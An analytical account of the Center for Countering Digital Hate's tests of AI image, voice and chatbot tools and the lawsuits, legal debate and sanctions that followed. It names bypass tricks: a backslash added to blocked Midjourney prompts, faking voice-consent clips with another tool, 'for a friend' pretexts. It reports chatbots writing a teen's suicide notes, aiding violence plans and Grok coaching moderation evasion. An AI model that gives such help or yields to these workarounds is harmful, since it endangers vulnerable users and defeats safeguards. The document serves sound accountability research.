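Midjourney made the clearest change. A week after CCDH's report, it was blocking prompts that named Biden or Trump. O'Brien (2024) tried one and confirmed the block in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. CCDH may have hastened the change, but the company had been publicly considering a ban since February. Its founder, David Holz, called the block temporary and said people determined to make deepfakes would find other tools that worked better.

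Midjourney's block on pictures of Biden and Trump was weak. In a retest that June, *AI election misinformation* (2024), CCDH got misleading pictures of the two men in half of its attempts, sometimes by adding a single backslash to a blocked prompt. Midjourney's rate for candidates in March had been 65 per cent. ChatGPT's overall rate was 28 per cent in March and 3.3 per cent in June, but this doesn't show an improvement, because the retest asked only about politicians and ChatGPT Plus had already blocked every candidate picture in March.

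For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), published at the end of May, CCDH tested the six publicly available voice-cloning tools with the most web traffic. Researchers uploaded recordings of eight American, British and European politicians and asked each tool for five false statements in each politician's voice, including a claim that bomb threats had delayed an election. A test counted as a failure if the voice was recognisable and at least two researchers thought the clip could mislead people. The tools failed 193 of the 240 tests, or 80 per cent.

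Speechify and PlayHT failed all 40 of their tests, Invideo AI failed 38, Descript 34, Veed 27 and ElevenLabs 14. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a recording of the speaker reading a set statement, which should have prevented anyone from cloning a voice from an old speech. The researchers got round this by using another company's tool to produce the statement in the politician's voice. Callum Hood, CCDH's head of research, argued that weak tools therefore make the others more vulnerable, according to Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024).

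ElevenLabs blocked all five statements for each of the five American and British politicians, and these 25 tests were the only ones blocked in the study. It produced convincing clips in 14 of 15 tests for the three EU politicians. The company had evidently built a list of protected voices and left these three off it. According to *AI tools easily create poll lies from politician's voices* (2024), ElevenLabs welcomed the report, said it was improving its safeguards and urged competitors to follow its lead. The other five companies did not reply.

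Ten months later, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* tested products from six companies, including four of the same tools. It focused mainly on fraud and found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify and PlayHT asked users only to tick a box saying they had permission, according to Dataconomy (2025). Descript still required a spoken statement, which a user could fake with another service.

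All these figures describe the products as they were when tested. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a newer image generator in 2025, and Meta bought PlayHT's maker the same year. Most of the other products have kept their names but run on newer models.

### What the percentages measure

A harmful response rate measures how often a tool's safeguards failed against the prompts researchers chose, not how often ordinary users come across the harm. Estimating that would require knowing how many people type such prompts, how hard they try after a refusal, and what they do with the result. A 41 per cent failure rate would affect far more people if one user in a hundred asked a chatbot for advice on starving than if one in a million did.

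Repeated attempts make a misleading image more likely. Suppose an image generator produces one on one attempt in five. A researcher who tries one plain prompt and five reworded ones has a 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent, chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The 20 per cent rate for a single request and the 74 per cent rate for a persistent user are both accurate, and *Fake Image Factories* measured something closer to the latter.

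CCDH had good reasons to test how the tools respond to persistent users. Hood told Prakash that people who want to spread disinformation will not give up after one refusal, and security researchers also look for a way into a system rather than study what the average visitor does. Companies had published rules against much of this material, and a test is a simple way to find out whether the companies enforce them. Outsiders have no better option, because only the companies can see what their users ask, just as only Facebook could have said how many people saw vaccine misinformation in 2021. Because the researchers write the prompts themselves, they don't need leaked data or the kind of scraping that X sued CCDH over.

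On an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users, CCDH found people sharing AI-generated diet plans and images and recommending particular tools to one another. CCDH did not count them, but the behaviour it simulated was real, which weakens Snap's objection that its users don't behave like this.

The image and voice studies did not separate safety from output quality. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but it scored better than Midjourney because researchers judged many of its pictures unrealistic. Veed blocked nothing, and all 13 of its passes were unconvincing recordings. By this measure, a product would appear less safe if its output improved while its safeguards stayed the same.

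The samples are also smaller than they look. Once a tool has cloned a politician's voice, it will usually say whatever the user types, so the 240 voice tests are closer to 48 independent tests, one for each pairing of tool and politician. Fowler's different results with the eating-disorder prompts show how much results can vary between runs. A difference of a few points between two tools means little, but the gap between 14 and 40 failures out of 40 tests is far too large to be chance.

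CCDH didn't measure the downsides of refusing requests. A chatbot that refused to discuss food at all would have scored perfectly in the eating-disorder study but been useless to someone looking for help with recovery. CCDH also didn't compare the AI tools with a search engine or ordinary photo-editing software, which would have shown how much the AI tools added to what a determined person could already find or make.

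Psychiatric Times (2025) misreported the eating-disorder study's results, stating that "32% to 41% of bot responses" were harmful. The 32 per cent figure was for image generators, and the 41 per cent figure was for all tests combined, including jailbreaks. Chatbots gave harmful responses to 23 per cent of plain prompts and 67 per cent of jailbroken ones.

The studies are good evidence that particular safeguards were missing or easy to bypass, and fairly good evidence that companies differed widely. ElevenLabs showed that blocking politicians' voices was possible, so it is hard to excuse competitors that blocked none. But the percentages are almost no evidence of how much harm the tools caused.

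### Why CCDH took up AI

Ahmed presented AI as a continuation of the problem CCDH already worked on. In CCDH's press release on Bard, he said that scientists had needed months and a great deal of money to learn what Covid did, while others could invent lies about it with little effort and spread them for free. Social media had made lies cheap to distribute, and in his foreword to the voice-cloning study, he argued that generative AI was now removing the cost of producing them.

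He also worried that convincing fakes would weaken people's trust in real evidence. He told the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2023 that people who can't tell what is real develop "epistemic anxiety", a craving for certainty that conspiracy theories seem to satisfy. He called this a recipe for autocracy. None of the four studies tested the idea, since CCDH measured what the tools would make and not how audiences reacted.

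CCDH had strong individual cases to show that AI fakes were already spreading, including the January 2024 robocalls in which a clone of Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Its statistics were weaker. *Fake Image Factories* reported that the number of user-written fact-checks on X mentioning AI images had risen by an average of 130 per cent a month for a year. Compounded over 12 months, that would be a rise of more than 20,000-fold, so jumps from very small numbers must account for much of the average.

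Some of the companies were familiar to CCDH. Google owned YouTube, which CCDH had pressed over Icke, and Snap ran a social network. Others, such as OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs, had no feed to study and made money from subscriptions, so CCDH could not use its old tactic of scaring off advertisers. It could still embarrass these companies and call for legislation.

CCDH's main accusation against AI companies was the one it had long made against social media companies, that they released products first and dealt with safety later. Ahmed blamed competition. In the introduction to *AI and Eating Disorders*, he wrote that no regulator was checking the commercial pressure to launch quickly, and in 2024 he accused AI companies of rushing for "first mover advantage". The argument has some force, since Google was planning to add AI across its products within months of Bard's release while telling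 critics that Bard was still an experiment.

CCDH extended its STAR Framework (safety by design, transparency, accountability and responsibility) to AI with few changes. Under safety by design, it wanted companies to test products before release, including against jailbreaks. For transparency, it asked for watermarks on AI-generated material, and Ahmed suggested that voice-cloning companies publish a library of the clips they had made so people could check suspicious recordings. For accountability, it called for binding safety standards across the industry and stronger election laws. CCDH also wanted AI companies and social media platforms to have staff ready to take emergency "break glass" measures when a fake began to spread.

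CCDH had little faith in voluntary promises. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI, agreed at the Munich Security Conference to work against deceptive election content. More AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that May. *Attack of the Voice Clones* says that CCDH produced all the fake images and voices in its two election studies after both sets of promises. That can't be true of the images, which its researchers made in February, three months before Seoul. Midjourney, which performed worst in the image study, had not signed the Munich agreement. This weakens the claim that signatories broke their word, but it supports CCDH's broader point that a voluntary agreement does nothing about companies that don't sign it.

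### Section 230 and a model's own words

Responsibility, the last part of STAR, depends on whether someone harmed by an AI tool can sue the company behind it. In 2023 Ahmed wrote that the owners of AI technologies had "no legal liability" for their products' harmful effects, but this was still an open legal question, and his answer was arguably wrong.

Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", such as a Facebook user. When Bard produced a 227-word monologue denying the Holocaust in CCDH's test, no other person wrote the words. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, which seems to include a company whose model composed it. On this reading, Section 230 should not protect a company from liability for what its model writes, and courts could apply ordinary rules on negligence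 and defective products.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in June 2023 to make clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI companies. Blumenthal said the companies must take responsibility for their business decisions "without any Section 230 legal shield", according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, published by Hawley's office. Opponents later blocked the bill on the Senate floor.

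The opposing legal view is that Section 230 can protect generative AI. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, has pointed out that a chatbot's output depends on the user's prompt and intention, so the user may be the real creator of a defamatory answer. Courts have also protected "content neutral" algorithms that sort or match users' material without altering it. Fortune (2025) reported that, by extension, a model that processes every prompt in the same neutral way might qualify. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) argued for protection, disputing the legal scholar Matt Perault's argument that ChatGPT is a co-creator of its output.

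Civil liberties groups also objected to Hawley's bill on practical grounds. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which later supported CCDH against X, signed a letter organised by TechFreedom warning that the bill oversimplified the issue and threatened free expression and content moderation. R Street's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* argued that the bill could expose a company to lawsuits even when someone used ChatGPT only to edit an essay, and that the user should be liable instead.

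The essay is a good example because the user supplies most of the content, and CCDH's tests also varied in how much the user supplied. In most of the voice-cloning tests, the researchers typed the lie word for word and the tool supplied only the voice. But when they gave Invideo AI a short statement about bomb threats, it wrote a minute-long speech in which Biden's voice urged people not to vote. A company has a much weaker claim to be a neutral tool when its product writes the speech. With jailbreaks, the harder a researcher works to extract a harmful answer, the easier it is to call the researcher its author. Bard's ten harmful answers to plain eating-disorder prompts are therefore more useful to CCDH in a legal argument than ChatGPT's twenty jailbroken ones.

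Whether Section 230 applies to chatbot output was still unresolved in January 2026, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Even if a court clearly ruled that it does not, a plaintiff would still need a valid claim. Someone injured by a chatbot's dieting advice might have one. But Holocaust denial and most false statements about climate change are legal in the United States whoever writes them, so such a ruling would do little about most of what CCDH got Bard to generate.

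## AI becomes a main line of work, 2025–2026

In its first AI studies, CCDH mostly tested whether a determined user could get round a tool's safeguards. From 2025 it paid more attention to children, and it again used test accounts, as it had on TikTok, to record what a chatbot would tell a 13-year-old.

### *Fake Friend*

For *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, CCDH researchers invented three American 13-year-olds and opened a ChatGPT account for each. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each character and worked through them in conversations of up to two hours. They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which gives software developers direct access to a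 model, and collected 1,200 responses.

They judged 638 of these, or 53 per cent, harmful, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report. The eating-disorder prompts drew harmful responses most often, at 66 per cent, so the rate for the other two topics combined was just under half. Altiorem's *Fake friend* adds that 47 per cent of the harmful responses offered a personalised follow-up, which CCDH saw as encouraging users to continue. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could usually get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

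ChatGPT also wrote suicide notes from one of the invented girls to her family and friends. Ahmed said he cried when he read them. KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the chatbot also often shared useful information, such as a crisis hotline, and that OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust.

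Repeating each prompt 20 times improved on the 2023 eating-disorder study, whose results changed when a journalist reran it. But the 1,200 responses still cover only 60 prompts, all chosen by CCDH, so the 53 per cent figure has the same limits as its earlier harmful response rates. Using the API also bypasses any protections OpenAI may add to the ChatGPT app. For parents, the long conversations in the app are more relevant evidence, though there were only three. They took place on accounts registered to children, and OpenAI did not check the users' ages or ask for proof of a parent's consent.

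In October 2025 CCDH tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, and its predecessor, GPT-4o, on 120 prompts about similar subjects. It counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI later promised more protection for teenagers, including alerts to parents when a child seemed to be in crisis. CCDH tested those promises in *Safety Not Found*, published in November 2026. It reported that 41 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82 per cent when researchers used simple tricks to get round refusals. The parental alerts failed in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which relays CCDH's press release. The fall from 53 to 41 per cent can be read as progress only if the two sets of prompts were equally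 hard. The result on alerts is easier to interpret because OpenAI had said what the feature would do.

### Three million images in 11 days

In its next large AI study, CCDH counted what real users had already made. The researchers wrote no prompts, so the study avoided the main weakness of prompt-based testing.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into X. In December 2025, its image editing became available to all X users, who could tag Grok's account under another person's photograph and ask for a changed version. Many asked it to undress the person. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok made and posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI-assisted analysis to sort the sample.

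Of the 20,000 images in the sample, 12,995 were sexualised, or 65 per cent. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the scaling from the sample to all 4.62 million images. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, so the total is roughly three million sexualised images, or 190 a minute over the 11 days.

CCDH used the same method to estimate the number of sexualised images that appeared to show children. It found 101 in the sample, about half of one per cent, and multiplied by 231 to get a little over 23,000.

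The estimate for children is much less certain than the total for all sexualised images. If random sampling error were the only source of error, the total of three million would be accurate to within about 30,000, or one per cent, while the range for children would be roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Labelling mistakes also matter far more with a small count. Correcting 20 wrongly labelled images in the larger group would barely change the three million, but correcting 20 adults mislabelled as children would cut the estimate for children by a fifth. Age is hard to judge from a picture, especially an artificial one, and the count of children could be too high or too low.

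CCDH used "sexualised" to cover a wide range of images. They included a schoolgirl's selfie that someone had edited to put her in a bikini, and six young girls in "micro bikinis", according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH's estimated total for children may therefore include pictures that fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Musk had said that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, "literally zero", but this does not address CCDH's count, which included pictures of children in swimwear. On 15 January, X was still showing 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample.

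CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or the original photographs and could not tell who had consented. Some of the three million images will have shown adults who asked for them, or people who never existed. But the study also left out anything that users made privately in Grok's own app and website.

The New York Times (2026) made a separate, conservative estimate that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. This supports the general scale of CCDH's figure, which is higher partly because it included men and children. Readers who distrust CCDH can reach much the same conclusion about the product from the newspaper's estimate.

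### *Killer Apps*

CCDH went back to writing prompts for *Killer Apps*, which it published with CNN in March 2026. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as teenagers tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in which the user was planning violence, such as a school shooting. Half the scenarios were set in the United States and half in Ireland. The user first showed signs of distress or an interest in violence, then asked practical questions.

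The researchers collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot. About 75 per cent gave some assistance, and 12 per cent discouraged the user. CCDH's *Help Protect Kids Online* summarises this as eight in ten chatbots "regularly" giving assistance.

Perplexity assisted in all its responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while ChatGPT did so in 61 per cent. Anthropic's Claude refused in 68 per cent and Snapchat's My AI in 54 per cent. Only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. My AI had done best on plain prompts in the 2023 eating-disorder study.

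The differences between chatbots are more informative than the 75 per cent average, which counts each product equally even though ChatGPT has vastly more users than a companion app such as Replika. Replacing two of the ten chatbots would also have changed the average. Since all ten faced the same scenarios, it is hard to blame the worst results on unfair prompts. Evidently, only some of the companies had built chatbots that connected a user's earlier remarks with a later request.

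OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model and that its answers contained only information available in a library or on the open web. The availability of the information is a serious objection to any claim about how much the chatbots would help an attacker, since CCDH again made no comparison with a search engine. It is a weaker defence of the chatbots' responses, because information that is usually harmless may be dangerous to give to someone who has just said he wants to hurt people, and a shop assistant who had heard the whole conversation would be expected to notice the danger.

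Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. The companies have since replaced the models that CCDH tested, so the percentages apply only to the products as they were in late 2025.

### What officials did with the research

The Grok study had the clearest later influence. On 24 March, the City of Baltimore (2026) filed a complaint asking a court to make xAI change Grok's design, and it quoted CCDH's totals in the fifth paragraph. Stempel (2026) also attributed the three million figure to CCDH.

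On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok. CCDH said that both attorneys general had cited its research, according to Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026), and coverage of the two complaints confirms this. Virginia's complaint cites CCDH's estimate of millions of sexualised images, more than 20,000 of them depicting children, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation* (2026). *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon's complaint cites the same study and includes its sample size.

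The defendants include X Corp., which was still trying to revive its own lawsuit against CCDH, and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Both states are suing under consumer-protection law, arguing that the companies promoted Grok and X as safe while leaving out ordinary safeguards and advertising a "spicy mode" for sexual content. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of "false reassurances" to millions of Virginians. Because the case centres on the company's own promises, it depends less on whether Section 230 covers a model's output.

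The company replied that sexual content involving minors "has no place on X or in Grok" and blamed users who had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had promptly tightened protections, and that it screens every prompt before Grok generates an image and checks every result. Oregon disputes that the fixes worked. Reuters also found in February that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people after users told it the subjects did not consent.

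CCDH's research gave these lawsuits an estimate of the scale of the problem, but there is little sign that it caused them. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations before CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. X had limited image generation to paying users on 8 and 9 January and announced further blocks on 14 January. Virginia's investigators tested Grok themselves and found that it would advise users on how to avoid its moderation. Oregon pointed to the companies' own reports of suspected child exploitation, which rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The states also have to show that a company deceived its customers, which a count of images cannot prove.

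CCDH has also said that *Fake Friend* is "helping" a lawsuit that Oregon brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over ChatGPT's dangers to children and what the company told parents. CCDH's description does not specify whether the complaint cites the study.

Ahmed also took the chatbot research to the New York City Council. He told members that technology companies' promises on AI safety fell short and cited the finding that most chatbots had helped plan violent attacks, according to an item Newsroom America carried on 6 October.

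The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA because it had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not because of CCDH's test results. The designation subjects ChatGPT to the law's risk rules and to independent audits. CCDH called it a significant development and held an online event on 14 September. *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (CCDH, 2026) advertised the event, at which CCDH researcher Amy King was to present the chatbot studies alongside officials from the Commission's DSA unit. The law could eventually make CCDH's work easier, because risk assessments and audits may reveal how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

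That month CCDH also opened a one-person office in Ottawa to press for a stronger version of Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act. *Why an international advocacy group is bringing its fight* (2026), an article on the Canadian news site BetaKit, names the Ronald S. Roadburg Foundation, a private charity, as the funder.

### The US government's case against Ahmed

On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa sanctions meant to keep Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, and four other Europeans out of the United States. One of the four was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped to create the DSA. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused the five of organised efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress" opinions they opposed.

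Ahmed already lived in Washington as a lawful permanent resident, with an American wife and child, so the sanction exposed him to detention and deportation. BetaKit describes him as having been denied a visa, which understates how serious his position was.

To explain the sanction, the government cited CCDH's older work. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, accused Ahmed of collaborating with the Biden administration against American citizens, and pointed to *The Disinformation Dozen* and its call for platforms to remove Kennedy, by then the health secretary. CCDH did make that call, and the White House did use its figures, but the word "coerce" is harder to justify, because CCDH could pressure platforms only through publicity and whatever advertisers or officials chose to do in response. With the sanction, the government penalized advocacy, which is close to what Rubio accused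 Ahmed of seeking.

Ahmed sued on 24 December, arguing that the government was punishing him for his speech. The next day a federal judge in New York, Vernon Broderick, temporarily barred officials from arresting or detaining him.

In July 2026 a court ruled against the wider policy Rubio had announced in May 2025, which restricts visas for foreigners whom the government accuses of censoring Americans. But on 8 September Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own case, holding that her court lacked jurisdiction. She did not rule on his conduct, or on whether the sanction was lawful or violated his right to free speech. A temporary order against detention normally ends with the case it belongs to unless a court extends it, so the dismissal put Ahmed at risk of being detained.

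Two days later CCDH said that the government was intensifying its efforts to penalise Ahmed. He appealed, and the legality of the sanction remains undecided. He has continued to run CCDH, and he testified in New York within weeks of the dismissal.

### From "Hate" to "Harm"

In autumn 2026 CCDH changed its public name to the Center for Countering Digital Harm. It kept its initials and changed its web address from counterhate.com to counterharm.com. The old name was still on the September event about ChatGPT and on the item about Ahmed's testimony of 6 October. The new name appears on CCDH's page for *"Homework Helper" Gone Wrong*, an online talk on 19 October, so the change came in roughly the first half of October. News reports of the Grok lawsuits in November kept the old name, under which CCDH had published the study.

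CCDH announced the name change on its website as the start of a new era of "tech accountability". BetaKit called it a rebrand, which does not necessarily change the registered name of either the British company or the American non-profit. The new name suits the recent work better, because that work covers harms other than hate, such as a chatbot giving a 13-year-old advice on starving herself.
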